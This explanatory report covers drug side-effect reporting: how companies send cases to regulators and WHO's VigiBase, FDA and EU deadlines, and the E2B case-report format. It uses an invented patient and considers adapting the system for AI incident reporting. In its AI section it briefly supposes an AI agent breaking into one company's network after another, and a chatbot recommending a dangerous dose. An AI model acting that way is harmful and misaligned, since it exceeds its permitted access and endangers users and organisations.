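# Drug side-effect reporting from companies to WHO's VigiBase, and whether the same chain could carry AI incident reports

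## How a suspected side effect travels from a patient to WHO's database

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment, understanding and prevention of harm from medicines and vaccines. Most of this work starts from case reports (officially individual case safety reports, or ICSRs), each describing one patient in whom somebody suspects that a medicine did harm. Drug companies must send these reports to national regulators. In each country a national centre, usually part of the regulator, collects them and sends them on to VigiBase, the global database of the World Health Organization (WHO). The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), a Swedish foundation, maintains VigiBase, which held about 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025, according to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026). This system is a working model for having companies report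 harm from artificial intelligence (AI), and how much of it could carry over depends on the details of how it works.

### Why trials miss rare harms

Regulators approve medicines based on small clinical trials. WHO's *What is Pharmacovigilance?* notes that these trials are also short and test the drug on selected people. Some side effects therefore emerge only when patients with other illnesses take the drug for years.

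A clinical trial can be too small to reveal a rare side effect. If a drug causes a reaction in a fraction *p* of patients, the chance that *n* patients include no case is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives an *n* of roughly 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a reaction that affects 1 patient in 1,000, a company would have to study about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case (Onakpoya, 2017, *Rare adverse events in clinical trials*). The rule assumes that the illness never occurs without the drug. A trial looking for extra heart attacks, which some patients will have anyway, needs far more people.

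Few new drugs are tested on 3,000 people before approval. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) covers the 498 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median number of people tested was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for rare-disease medicines. With those medians, the formula gives an 83% chance that a typical ordinary medicine produced at least one case of a 1-in-1,000 reaction before approval, and a 28% chance for a typical rare-disease medicine. For a 1-in-10,000 reaction, the chances are 16% and 3%. The yearly median for all new medicines was about 1,900 in 2011 and has generally stayed below 900 since 2017.

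Regulators knowingly leave rare harms to be found after approval. E1, the international guideline on how many people to study before approval, sets a minimum of 1,000 for drugs taken long-term for non-life-threatening conditions. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, quotes its statement that drug development "is not expected to characterize rare adverse events", such as those that affect 1 in 1,000 patients. This approach makes sense only if someone keeps monitoring drugs once they are in use.

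### Thalidomide and the WHO programme

Doctors have taken decades to recognise some drugs' side effects. Jan Venulet, a former chief of WHO's drug monitoring programme, gave examples at a conference for the programme's 25th anniversary, whose proceedings the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) published as *Drug Surveillance* (1994). Doctors needed 47 years to discover that the painkiller aminophenazone could poison the bone marrow. They needed 39 years to identify aspirin as a cause of stomach bleeding, and another 20 before most of them accepted it.

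Doctors gave thalidomide to pregnant women for morning sickness, and in 1961 news broke that it caused severe limb deformities in their babies. *Adverse drug reactions (ADRS) reporting* puts the number of affected children at about ten thousand. In 1963 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, passed a resolution on the need to spread information about drug reactions quickly. WHO's *The Importance of Pharmacovigilance* (2002) treats this resolution as the origin of WHO's later drug-monitoring programme. The Assembly also invited countries to collect information on serious reactions systematically, especially after a drug's release, according to the St Vincent and the Grenadines Ministry of Health.

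The United States funded the pilot project with a grant. President Lyndon Johnson wrote, in a letter that Venulet reproduced, that the grant would let WHO develop "a worldwide early warning system for drugs". The project opened on 7 February 1968 in Alexandria, Virginia, with twelve posts and ten participating countries, all with existing national centres. It received 24,719 case reports in two years. The World Health Assembly approved of the results in 1970, and the centre moved to WHO's headquarters in Geneva.

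In 1978 the day-to-day operations moved again, to Uppsala, where the Swedish government paid the running costs. At the CIOMS conference, Ralph Edwards, then the centre's director, described a staff of six: four pharmacists, a programmer and a medical director. Uppsala Monitoring Centre now describes itself as a self-funded, non-profit foundation with around 200 staff. It says it runs the WHO programme under an agreement between Sweden and WHO and supports more than 180 member countries and regions.

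Countries pool their reports because a single country, like a clinical trial, may have too few users of a drug to reveal a rare side effect. If a drug harms 1 user in 100,000, a country with 50,000 users should expect half a case on average, which is too few to show a pattern. Twenty such countries together should expect ten cases.

### One patient's reaction

Ana, an invented patient aged 62, starts a new tablet for arthritis and develops jaundice three weeks later. A hospital admits her, finds that her liver is inflamed and stops the tablet. Her consultant knows there are other possible causes, including a virus, but the timing makes her suspect the tablet. If the consultant instead blamed the virus and moved on, there would be no report, and no later step in the chain could make up for that.

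She mentions the case to a representative of the company that holds the licence for the tablet (legally, the marketing authorisation holder). That conversation can start the time limit for reporting the case. The US Food and Drug Administration's *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* (2026) gives the rules for this stage. It is the US edition of a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, where regulators and drug companies agree on common technical rules. Under it, the time limit runs from day zero, the day on which anyone working for the company, including contractors, has the minimum information for a valid report.

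The company's safety staff write up the case and ask the consultant for any missing details. They must also decide whether the reaction is serious and whether the product's label already mentions it. Ana's reaction is serious because it put her in hospital. A reaction also counts as serious if it kills, threatens life, disables, causes a birth defect, prolongs a hospital stay or is otherwise medically important. If the label does not mention liver inflammation, Ana's reaction is also unexpected, and the company must send the report to the regulator, generally within 15 calendar days.

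The national centre checks the report and stores it. Edwards told the CIOMS conference that in most countries the centre also had medical assessors judge how likely the drug was to be the cause, often with the help of a committee of specialists. The centre then sends the report to Uppsala. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* asks members to send their reports at least every quarter and preferably more often. Ana's report could therefore leave the company on day 15, just miss a quarterly batch, and enter VigiBase more than 100 days after day zero without anyone having broken a rule. The quarterly schedule is itself only a request. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *How to understand data on side effects* explains that each country chooses what it submits and when.

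In VigiBase, Ana's report joins others about the same tablet. Perhaps two more countries have each sent in a case of liver inflammation without giving it much weight. Three similar cases may be enough for someone to look more closely. If the suspicion holds up, it becomes a signal, which is information suggesting a previously unknown harm, or a change in a known one, that deserves investigation.

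UMC then shares early concerns with the members, who also share signals and decisions with one another, and WHO publishes a newsletter on drug safety. UMC has no regulatory authority, so each country's regulator decides whether to change a label, write to doctors or take a drug off the market.

Venulet's records from the 1970s give some idea of how much the time from signal to follow-up can vary. On 30 September 1972 the WHO centre recognised a signal linking heparin, a blood thinner, to fainting and dizziness. A national centre followed it up in under four months, and the manufacturer went back to an older preservative. On 30 March 1973 the WHO centre recognised a signal linking the antibiotic clindamycin to inflammation of the bowel. The follow-up is dated August 1974, and the British regulatory warning came in 1976. The WHO centre still worked with punched cards, but better computers would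 probably not have prevented the clindamycin delay, because it came after the centre had recognised the signal.

### Routes that bypass the company

Ana's consultant could have skipped the company and reported directly to the national centre. This was the normal route in 1993, when Edwards said that national centres usually received reports directly from doctors and other health professionals, and that most reports came through industry in only a few countries. The programme grew mostly on reports from people who weren't selling the drugs, so "company self-reporting" is an incomplete description of drug safety.

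Ana could also file a report herself. In 2003, Denmark and the Netherlands became the first European countries to let patients report directly to the regulator, according to *EudraVigilance*, a page from the patient-education project EUPATI. Patients and professionals in the European Union can now report to either the regulator or the company, and either way the report ends up in EudraVigilance, the EU's database.

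How much patients contribute depends heavily on where they live. In a master's thesis, *Global Reporting Patterns of Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions*, Dhakal (2025) analysed VigiBase reports from 2010 to 2022, excluding those on Covid-19 vaccines. In the most developed countries, patients and other laypeople first raised the suspicion in about 47% of the reports that identified a type of reporter. In the least developed countries, they did so in 14% of such reports, and physicians in almost half. Because these figures only cover who first raised the suspicion, a patient's complaint may still have reached the regulator through a company.

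The same case can also be reported by more than one route. A company that learns of a case from one regulator may have to report it to others, and a case that a doctor publishes in a medical journal can also become a company report. Everyone who handles the reports later therefore has to check for duplicates.

### Four facts and a suspicion

Under the FDA guideline, a valid report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, at least one suspected reaction (or another reportable observation, such as an overdose) and at least one suspect drug. According to RAPS, initials, age or sex are enough to make a patient identifiable, and initials, an address or a qualification are enough for a reporter. These details are meant to establish that a real person took the drug and that a real person is behind the report. If any of the four elements is missing, the company should try to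 find it, and the case does not qualify as a report until the company has all four.

The reporter is the person who supplied the facts, here the consultant, and the company that passes them on is only the sender. Some countries also want reports of near misses, such as when a pharmacist catches a wrong prescription before anyone takes the drug. The guideline does not require a patient for these reports.

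The four do not include proof that the drug was responsible. The guideline separates an adverse event, which is anything bad that happens to a patient after taking a medicine, from an adverse reaction, where a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility. But an unprompted report from a doctor or patient counts as a suspected reaction even if they say nothing about the cause. A company submits cases collected through its own organised programmes only if either the reporter or the company finds a causal link reasonably possible.

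A report in VigiBase records someone's suspicion that a drug caused harm. Uppsala Monitoring Centre compares the reports to flags that mark something for a closer look, and says that closer analysis often finds no link to the drug. Some countries collect every adverse event, while others collect only those that an assessor thinks the drug may have caused. Comparing the number of reports on two drugs therefore doesn't show which is more dangerous.

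A report requires only a suspicion that a drug caused the reaction, not proof, so the system receives early signs of real side effects along with a great many worthless reports. Venulet, who had trained in laboratory pharmacology, at first thought this was a weak foundation. He recalled Bill Inman, a fellow specialist in drug safety, comparing the task to looking for nuggets of gold in a huge pile of garbage, and said it took him some time to believe it could be done. He answered critics of single reports by pointing out that the first sign of many recently discovered reactions had been one case in a medical journal. A system that required proof would have rejected those cases.

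### AI incidents and AI emergencies

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. Definitions, including legal ones, differ on whether near misses count. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and a user takes it, that is an incident under any definition, but if a pharmacist steps in first, only some definitions count it. An AI emergency is an incident that may spread or worsen within hours or days unless someone acts, such as an AI agent breaking into one company's network after another. Ana's inflamed liver is an emergency for her, but it cannot spread to other patients, and new cases appear only as fast as people take the tablet.

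People compare the two fields because the problem that led to pharmacovigilance seems to recur with AI. An AI developer, meaning the company that trains and supplies a model, tests it in a limited set of situations and then releases it to far more users than any test could cover. Rare failures show up in use. The developer is often well placed to hear of them but has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and users in one country may see too few to notice a pattern. Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the two problems are similar enough to justify copying the drug reporting system. Legal texts set out who must report what, and by when, for drugs and for AI. A technical standard, E2B, specifies the contents of an electronic case report. Operating records show how long reports take in practice, statistical tests show how often the search for signals succeeds, and case histories of past drug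 crises show how long it took anyone to act. Research on AI incidents is mostly recent and much thinner than the evidence from six decades of drug monitoring.

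## What the law requires of drug companies, and by when

American and European law both give drug companies 15 calendar days to report the most urgent cases. In the United States the deadline covers reactions that are both serious and unexpected, while in the European Union it covers every serious reaction, including those already on the label.

### Medicines on the American market

The American duties are in section 314.80 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, published online as eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*. A company must report a serious and unexpected reaction in any country within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. It must look for reactions in studies, medical journals and unpublished papers, as well as in letters from doctors.

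If a drug's label mentions only hepatitis, a case of liver tissue death still counts as unexpected because it is more severe. A company therefore can't use a mild warning to avoid reporting more severe cases within 15 days.

Companies generally report other reactions in American patients in a periodic report. They file one every quarter for the first three years after approval and one a year after that, with 30 days to prepare a quarterly report and 60 days for an annual one. Suppose a patient taking an old blood thinner that carries a warning about fatal bleeding bleeds to death the day after the anniversary of the drug's approval. The death is serious but expected, so the company may lawfully report it about 14 months later. This schedule is reasonable if the regulator mainly wants to learn about unknown harms, but it is a poor way to notice that a known harm has become more common.

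Packers and distributors named on the label have the same 15-day reporting duty. They can meet it by passing serious cases to the licence holder within five calendar days. The licence holder then has 15 days to report to the FDA, so the FDA may not receive such a case until day 20.

Under the regulation, a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the company may still deny that it did. Without that clause, a company's lawyers would have good reason to argue over every case before the company reported it.

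In March 2026 the FDA began merging its side-effect databases into a single system. This does not change companies' reporting duties, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

### Medicines still in trials

A separate rule, section 312.32 (eCFR's *IND safety reporting*), covers drugs still being tested. A company files an IND, or investigational new drug application, with the FDA before it tests a new drug on people. The trial's sponsor, usually the drug's developer, has seven calendar days after first receiving the information to report an unexpected reaction that killed a patient or put one at immediate risk of death. For other serious and unexpected reactions, the limit is 15 calendar days. The sponsor must also warn all the investigators to whom it supplies the drug, because they may still be giving it to patients.

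These 15 days start when the sponsor determines that the case qualifies. A sponsor that takes ten days to decide could report on day 25. In its own summary of the rule, the FDA counts the 15 days from first receipt, which is stricter than the wording of the regulation.

The rule for trials also requires more evidence of cause, since many trial patients are ill and some will get worse whatever they take. One case is enough if the event is rare and typical of drug damage, such as liver injury. If the event is uncommon but not typical of drug damage, such as a ruptured tendon, the sponsor may need more than one case. If patients would often have had the event anyway, single cases are almost no evidence of cause, so the sponsor has to compare groups and report the event when it is more frequent among those taking the drug.

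Under the 15-day rule, sponsors must also report animal or laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to people, such as cancer or birth defects, even if no one has been hurt.

### Medicines on the European market

In the European Union, Article 107 of Directive 2001/83/EC requires companies to report serious cases from anywhere in the world within 15 days and non-serious cases from within the EU within 90 days. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway have adopted the same rules, according to *Guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2025) from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the Heads of Medicines Agencies (HMA), the network of national regulators.

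Companies file reports electronically to EudraVigilance, which EMA runs. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the system forwards reports to national regulators and sends cases from within the EU directly to Uppsala. A company with licences in twenty European countries can therefore file once. Companies have had to send non-serious cases to EudraVigilance only since November 2017.

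The table compares the two sets of rules for reports that doctors or patients send in unprompted. In the FDA column, "domestic" means the patient was in the United States; in the EudraVigilance column, it means the patient was in the EU or one of the three associated countries.

| Case | Deadline to the FDA | Deadline to EudraVigilance |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, not on the label, domestic | 15 days | 15 days |
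| Serious, on the label, domestic | Next periodic report | 15 days |
| Not serious, domestic | Next periodic report | 90 days |
| Serious, not on the label, foreign | 15 days | 15 days |
| Serious, on the label, foreign | No individual report | 15 days |
| Not serious, foreign | No individual report | No individual report |

If a patient in Germany has a serious reaction that the American label already lists, the company must send the case to EudraVigilance within 15 days but never has to send the FDA an individual report. Anyone comparing the two databases has to allow for such differences before concluding that companies report less diligently to one regulator than to the other.

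### One case by the calendar

To see how the deadlines work, suppose Ana, the invented patient with the inflamed liver, lives in Portugal, and the company also sells her arthritis tablet in the United States. Neither country's label mentions liver inflammation.

On Thursday 1 October 2026 her consultant tells the company's representative that the tablet may be causing jaundice. The company doesn't yet have a valid report, because the consultant hasn't described a particular patient. On Monday 5 October the consultant adds that the patient is a woman of 62. The company now has a patient, a reporter, a reaction and a drug, so Monday is day zero. The representative doesn't tell headquarters until Thursday 8 October, but the deadline doesn't move, because the representative works for the company. The report is due by Tuesday 20 October, so the safety staff have 12 of the 15 days left.

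Ana's reaction is serious and unexpected, so the company must report it to both EudraVigilance and the FDA by 20 October. If it sells the tablet in Britain, it must also check the rules there. Britain uses the EU guidance with the changes listed in *Exceptions and modifications to the EU guidance on good pharmacovigilance practices*. One illness in Portugal can therefore create work in every country where the company holds a licence. Europe also receives reports from abroad. In 2025, about 64% of the reports on marketed medicines that EMA processed in EudraVigilance came from outside the European Economic Area.

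The company sends its first report on 19 October. On Monday 2 November the hospital sends Ana's blood tests, which rule out the common hepatitis viruses. The new information starts a new 15-day period, with 2 November as day zero, so a follow-up report is due by Tuesday 17 November. It carries the same case number as the first report, so that a database can attach it to Ana's case instead of counting a second patient. The American rule also requires the company to investigate promptly. If the hospital had refused to help, the company would have had to keep a record of its attempts to get the information.

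E2D(R1), the revised international guideline behind these rules, took effect in the EU on 18 March 2026, according to EMA. *ICH E2D(R1) Goes Live in EU*, in the trade newsletter RegIntelHub Weekly, says companies had until 18 September to update their processes. One of the revision's changes is to the definition of patient support programmes, in which a company or its contractors keep in touch with people taking its drug. A nurse who phones hundreds of patients a month will hear about many illnesses the drug did not cause, so how the company sorts those calls can greatly affect the number of reports it sends.

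### A quicker route for urgent problems

The EU has a faster route than the 15-day report for an "emerging safety issue". EMA and HMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines this as a problem that the company considers urgent because it could have a major effect on public health or on the balance between a medicine's benefits and risks. Examples include an unexpected rise in deaths during a study and another country's decision to suspend the drug. The company should write to EMA and the national regulators within three working days. If the issue arises from a single case, the company must also file the ordinary case report.

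The three days start only when the company has established that the problem meets the definition, so a company that takes two weeks to decide this hasn't missed the deadline. Weekends don't count, so a company that recognises a problem on a Friday can report it to the regulators the following Wednesday and still be on time. The regulators should then assess it promptly, but the guidance sets no deadline for them.

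The three-day limit is also guidance, not law. EMA and HMA use "shall" for legal requirements and "should" for advice on how to meet them, and they use "should" for this limit. The underlying legal duty is general and requires companies to tell the authorities about any new information that might affect the licence. The guidance also warns companies not to overload the channel with less urgent matters. That helps regulators spot real emergencies, but it leaves companies to decide what is urgent when they stand to lose sales.

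Even so, the fast route saves a lot of time. Regulators have up to 30 days to confirm an ordinary signal. If EMA's safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, then wants more data, the company usually gets two months to reply and the committee has 60 days to assess the answer. EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) gives the two-month and 60-day periods. With the initial 30 days, they add up to about five months.

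The three-day limit dates from the 2017 version of Module IX, and in January 2026 EMA was still referring companies to that module for the procedure. EMA planned to revise the module in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026). In February 2026 its guidance page, *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)*, still listed the changes as upcoming. The revision's stated purpose is to bring the module into line with new legislation. That legislation doesn't mention emerging safety issues, so it gave EMA no reason to change the limit.

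The United States also has a limit of three working days, but it applies to faults in products that companies have already distributed, such as contamination. Companies report these faults in "field alert reports" under section 314.81 (eCFR, *Other postmarketing reports*).

### Why companies stopped sending in their own signals

Until August 2025, European law required companies to report patterns as well as individual cases. A company that found a new signal in EudraVigilance had to check it and inform EMA and the national regulators at once. In practice, this applied only in a pilot that started on 22 February 2018 and covered a limited list of active substances, according to EMA's *Signal management*.

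From then until December 2025, companies sent 61 stand-alone notifications. Regulators considered 13 of them valid and confirmed one, which EMA's safety committee evaluated in 2023. In 2025 alone, the same committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, all of which had come through EMA, which validated 33, or the member states, whose regulators validated 27.

The pilot is weak evidence that companies are bad at finding signals or don't try very hard. It more likely shows that a second search of the same data adds little. The pilot covered medicines already under additional monitoring, which regulators were watching closely themselves. The companies were therefore searching the same database as the regulators for the same patterns, and they could see fewer details of other companies' cases. A company that was sure of a new risk could also apply to change the label or discuss the signal in its next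 periodic safety report, and neither would have counted among the 61.

That lesson may not apply to AI. EMA can search nearly everything the companies searched in the pilot, while an AI developer may hold records of how people use its model that no regulator can see. If so, a developer's own findings could be much more useful than the drug companies' were.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) abolished the notification duty from 12 August 2025. In practice, it also extended the duty to monitor EudraVigilance from the companies in the pilot to every company with a medicine on the European market. A company that finds a signal now handles it under its own procedures. If its evaluation supports the signal, the company updates the label and covers the evaluation in its periodic report, if it has to file one. If the matter is urgent, it can still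 use the three-day route. Most of the regulation's other changes applied from 12 February 2026. They were supposed to reduce paperwork, but Sidley's *Adapting to Change Key Compliance Risks Under the Revised EU Pharmacovigilance Rules* (2025), another law firm's briefing, says that many companies have found them complicated.

### The responsible person, inspections and penalties

Under Article 104 of Directive 2001/83/EC, every company must have a qualified person in the EU who is responsible for its pharmacovigilance (the QPPV). When the safety committee wants more data about a signal, EMA sends the request to the QPPV. Every six months, the QPPV or a deputy also reviews who in the company may use EudraVigilance. The American regulation requires companies to have written procedures and keep records for ten years, but it doesn't require a named person.

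Many companies hire contractors to collect and process their reports, which makes it easier for a case to get lost between two firms. The 2025 regulation therefore requires contracts to set out who does what and forbids contractors to subcontract the work without the company's written consent. Regulators may inspect a contractor even if its contract has no clause on inspections. EMA and HMA have updated their inspection guideline to match the regulation, according to RAPS's *EMA and HMA update guideline on GVP inspections*.

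American inspectors can't check every report either. Old FDA instructions, archived online in 2004, told them that if a company had many reports, they should concentrate on the drugs most likely to cause unexpected reactions. If they found serious deficiencies, the instructions told them to look at the number and qualifications of the company's staff.

A company that fails to keep records and make reports can lose its US approval for the drug, which would end sales there. This penalty is hard to use because withdrawing a useful drug would also hurt the patients who depend on it. The EU has a more practical penalty in Commission Regulation (EC) No 658/2007, which allows fines of up to 5% of a company's annual EU turnover for breaches involving medicines with an EU-wide licence. Member states set their own penalties for other medicines.

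In December 2025, EMA added a milder measure. It now automatically notifies every organisation that files reports how many of its reports arrived on time and how many were late. EMA produces the figures monthly and counts from day zero.

### Cases that never get a deadline

These deadlines apply only to companies and the firms and people working for them, not to Ana's consultant. If she had never mentioned the tablet, the company could have reported nothing and still complied fully with the law.

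A case can also go missing if the representative hears about Ana and forgets to tell headquarters. The company has then broken the rule, but EMA's notices won't show it. They are based on a comparison of the date a report arrived with the date the company says it received the information, so they only cover reports the company sent. An inspector might find the missing case by comparing the company's correspondence with its safety database, if the representative wrote something down.

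## The E2B format: what a machine-readable case report contains

Ana's company has to send her case to two regulators, whose computers should be able to load it without anyone retyping it. E2B is the international standard for sending cases this way. It numbers every item of information a case report can contain and specifies how the sender must write each one. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) maintains the standard, and the current version is E2B(R3).

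### Why everyone uses the same form

Companies send case reports to each other and to regulators, and regulators send them to each other and to VigiBase. These reports used to be on paper forms that differed from country to country. If 100 companies reported to 30 regulators and every regulator had its own electronic format, the companies would have to build 3,000 converters in total. With a common format, each of the 130 organisations would need only one.

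E2B(R3) is based on ISO/HL7 27953-2, a more general message standard published in 2011 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and Health Level Seven (HL7), which writes standards for health data. The ISO/HL7 standard defines the message's structure in XML, a widely used language for labelling data. ICH's *Implementation Guide for Electronic Transmission of Individual Case Safety Reports (ICSRs)* (2016) defines each field and the values it may take. A companion ISO/HL7 standard provides a framework that also covers medical devices, veterinary drugs, cosmetics and dietary supplements.

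The previous version, R2, has different field numbers and uses an older markup language. FDA's *Electronic Submission of Postmarketing Individual Case Safety Reports* (2026) explains that R2 records why a case was serious once for the whole case, whereas R3 records it for each reaction. R3 lets the sender include attachments, such as a chest X-ray, in the message. According to ICH (2025), it also added a way to mark a report as a correction.

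### Ana's report, field by field

The table shows the main fields of the message that the company sends to EudraVigilance on 19 October 2026. Ana also takes a blood pressure tablet, which nobody suspects of causing the reaction.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| N.1.3, N.1.4 | Agreed identifiers | The company is the sender and EudraVigilance the receiver |
| C.1.1 | PT-EXAMPLECO-2041 | The sender's case number |
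| C.1.2 | 20261019154210+0100 | Date and time the company created this version |
| C.1.3 | 1 | Unprompted report |
| C.1.4 | 20261005 | Date the company first had a valid report |
| C.1.5 | 20261005 | Date of the most recent information |
| C.1.7 | true | Qualifies for fast reporting under local rules |
| C.1.8.1 | PT-EXAMPLECO-2041 | Worldwide case number |
| C.2.r.3, C.2.r.4 | PT, 1 | The reporter is a physician in Portugal |
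| C.3.1 | 1 | The sender is a drug company |
| D.1 | MSK | The company knows the patient's initials but is withholding them |
| D.2.2, D.5 | 62 years, 2 | Age and sex (female) |
| E.i.1.2 | "liver inflammation with jaundice" | The consultant's words in English |
| E.i.2.1b | Eight-digit code for jaundice | The reaction in the medical dictionary MedDRA |
| E.i.3.2c | true | The reaction caused or prolonged a hospital stay |
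| E.i.7 | 2 | Ana is recovering |
| G.k.1 (first drug) | 1 | The arthritis tablet is a suspect |
| G.k.4.r.1 to G.k.4.r.3 | 50, mg, 1, day | She took 50 mg every day |
| G.k.8 | 1 | The hospital stopped the drug |
| G.k.9.i.3.1 | 21 days | Time from first dose to reaction |
| G.k.1 (second drug) | 2 | She was also taking the blood-pressure tablet |
| H.1 | Free text | The story of the case |

**The message header (N)** works like an envelope, and receivers don't usually keep it. A company can send many messages in one batch, but each message contains exactly one report.

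**Case identification and sender (C).** The case numbers in C.1.1 and C.1.8.1 start out identical. An organisation that passes the case on should put its own number in C.1.1 and list the previous sender's number under C.1.9.1, but it must not change the worldwide number in C.1.8.1. If Ana's case reaches Uppsala through both Europe and the United States, the matching worldwide numbers show that both reports describe the same illness.

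The worldwide number doesn't help if the consultant also reports to Portugal's national centre. The centre would create a new electronic report with a different worldwide number, and someone would have to spot the duplicate from the medical details. Matching by case number can also produce false matches. In *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026) got some when they searched VigiBase for FDA cases this way, because other national databases use similar numbers.

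The "PT" in Ana's case number stands for the reporter's country, which may not be where the reaction happened. If a Portuguese doctor reports a headache that a patient had in Brazil, the case number still begins with PT, and a separate field (E.i.9) records Brazil.

**Patient (D).** R3 has codes that show why a value is missing. ASKU means someone asked and got no answer, while NASK means nobody asked. MSK, the code in Ana's report, means the sender has the information but is withholding it, usually for privacy.

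Most patient fields are optional, and senders often leave them empty. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that, excluding reports on Covid-19 vaccines, 76.6% of VigiBase reports included the patient's age and only 5.8% included weight. An analyst who wants to know whether a drug mainly harms patients with low body weight can therefore use only a small fraction of the database.

Each report describes one patient. If a drug taken in pregnancy harms only the baby, the patient block describes the baby, a sub-block describes the mother, and the dose recorded is the one the mother took. If the drug harms both, the company files two reports and links them through field C.1.10. The format has no field for the number of people harmed, so an AI version would need one for incidents with many victims.

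**Reactions (E).** The sender gives the reporter's own words, with an English translation if necessary, and then a code. In Ana's case, the consultant reported liver inflammation with jaundice, but the safety staff mistakenly coded only the jaundice. Because the message also includes the consultant's words, a later reader can see the omission.

The **tests block (F)** is optional, and Ana's first report doesn't have one because the hospital hasn't sent her results. The block has room for a result, its unit and the laboratory's normal range. Senders should include negative results as well as positive ones, since a negative virus test makes the drug a more likely cause.

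**Drugs (G).** Every drug gets its own block, and G.k.1 records its role: suspect, concomitant (taken at the same time but not suspected), interacting or not administered. If a pharmacist hands over the wrong medicine, "not administered" lets the report list the drug the patient should have had. The role follows the reporter's view, and the company chooses it only if the reporter hasn't given or implied one. If the reporter suspects a drug, the company can't relabel it as concomitant, even if it thinks the drug didn't cause the reaction.

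The company can record its disagreement in the G.k.9 fields, which hold separate verdicts on whether each drug caused each reaction, along with who reached them and by what method. The consultant's "related" can appear beside the company's "unlikely related". ICH doesn't standardise the methods or the wording, so one company's "possibly related" may be another's "unlikely", and comparing these verdicts across companies would be risky.

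**Narrative (H).** Every report must include a written account of up to 100,000 characters. The reporter's comments, the company's diagnosis and the company's comments each have their own field. Separating evidence from opinion in this way is probably the most useful part of the design for any system in which companies report on their own products. Organisations that pass a case on must leave the medical information unchanged, but may add their own view of seriousness and cause.

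### Follow-ups, amendments and nullifications

Ana's case changes after 19 October. On 2 November the hospital sends her blood tests, and the company files a follow-up. Three weeks later the company finds the coding mistake in an internal review and files an amendment, adding the code for liver inflammation. For the last column, suppose a further check of the company's notes shows that the consultant had named another firm's tablet. The whole case is then an error, and the company nullifies it.

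| Field | First report | Follow-up | Amendment | Nullification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case numbers (C.1.1, C.1.8.1) | PT-EXAMPLECO-2041 | Same | Same | Same |
| Version created (C.1.2) | 19 October | 16 November | 23 November | 30 November |
| First received (C.1.4) | 5 October | 5 October | 5 October | 5 October |
| Most recent information (C.1.5) | 5 October | 2 November | 2 November | 2 November |
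| Type of change (C.1.11.1) | Empty | Empty | 2 | 1 |
| Reason (C.1.11.2) | Empty | Empty | Reaction coded incompletely | Wrong company's product |

The date in C.1.5 changes only when a primary source, here the hospital, supplies new information. It stays the same when the company revises the report on its own, so a regulator can tell new evidence from a correction. The receiver identifies the latest version of a case by the date in C.1.2, which changes with every version.

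If the company later has to report a case it nullified, it must give the case new numbers. Corrections also have to pass through the whole chain, so if a national centre sends its reports to Uppsala once a quarter, a nullified case could stay in VigiBase for about three months after the company withdrew it.

### Checks and receipts

The receiving computer checks each message against the rules before loading it. Some fields are always compulsory, and others become compulsory when a related field is filled in. For example, a dose must have a unit. At least one drug must have a role other than concomitant. No date may be in the future, so a report sent from Tokyo in the morning without a time zone may fail the check in Washington, where it is still the previous day.

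The receiver then returns an acknowledgement with a code for the whole batch. AA means that every report went through, AE means that some reports need attention, and AR means that the computer couldn't read the file and the company must resend the whole batch. Each report also gets its own code, CA if it was loaded and CR if it contained a fatal error. A loaded report can still come back with a warning.

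These checks are good at catching incomplete reports but poor at catching false ones. Ana's first report would pass with the wrong reaction in it, because jaundice is a valid code. A report that named the wrong company's tablet would also pass.

### Why the format needs dictionaries

MedDRA, a dictionary developed by ICH, gives each medical concept a code. Without these codes, senders would describe reactions in their own words, and a computer would have to work out that "yellow eyes", "jaundice" and "icterícia" mean the same thing. Twelve E2B fields take MedDRA codes, including those for the patient's medical history, the reason for taking the drug and the cause of death. A maintenance organisation updates the dictionary, and its physicians review changes that users propose.

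The sender picks the Lowest Level Term, the most specific kind of entry, that comes closest to the reporter's words. These terms belong to broader Preferred Terms, which belong to larger groups, up to whole organ systems, so an analyst can search for one form of hepatitis or for all liver problems. Panajotovikj and Mestres counted 24,537 different Preferred Terms in VigiBase and three national databases. With so many to choose from, two careful people may code the same illness differently. Barrett and colleagues found reactions more ambiguous to code than drugs, and even two reports of the same case may not match.

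Drugs need a dictionary because one product can have different brand names in different countries. E2B(R3) requires the name the reporter used, and it has fields for international product identifiers from ISO. But those identifiers weren't ready when ICH wrote the guide, so the guide allows regional codes and plain text in the meantime. VigiBase uses WHODrug Global, an international drug dictionary that links products to their active substances and classes of similar drugs.

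Suppose six countries each have two reports of liver inflammation after the same substance, which is sold under a different name in each. A search for one brand name and one phrase would find at most two of these cases without the dictionaries, and all twelve with them. Statistical signal detection depends on such counts, so a report with a bad code can be as useless as a missing one, even if it was transmitted perfectly.

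### How long agreement and adoption took

ICH approved the first version of E2B on 17 July 1997 and modified it in November 2000. It released the first draft of what became R3 for public comment in May 2005. A year later it decided to develop the message with outside standards bodies, and ISO published the result in November 2011. ICH published the finished guide in April 2013, eight years after the first draft.

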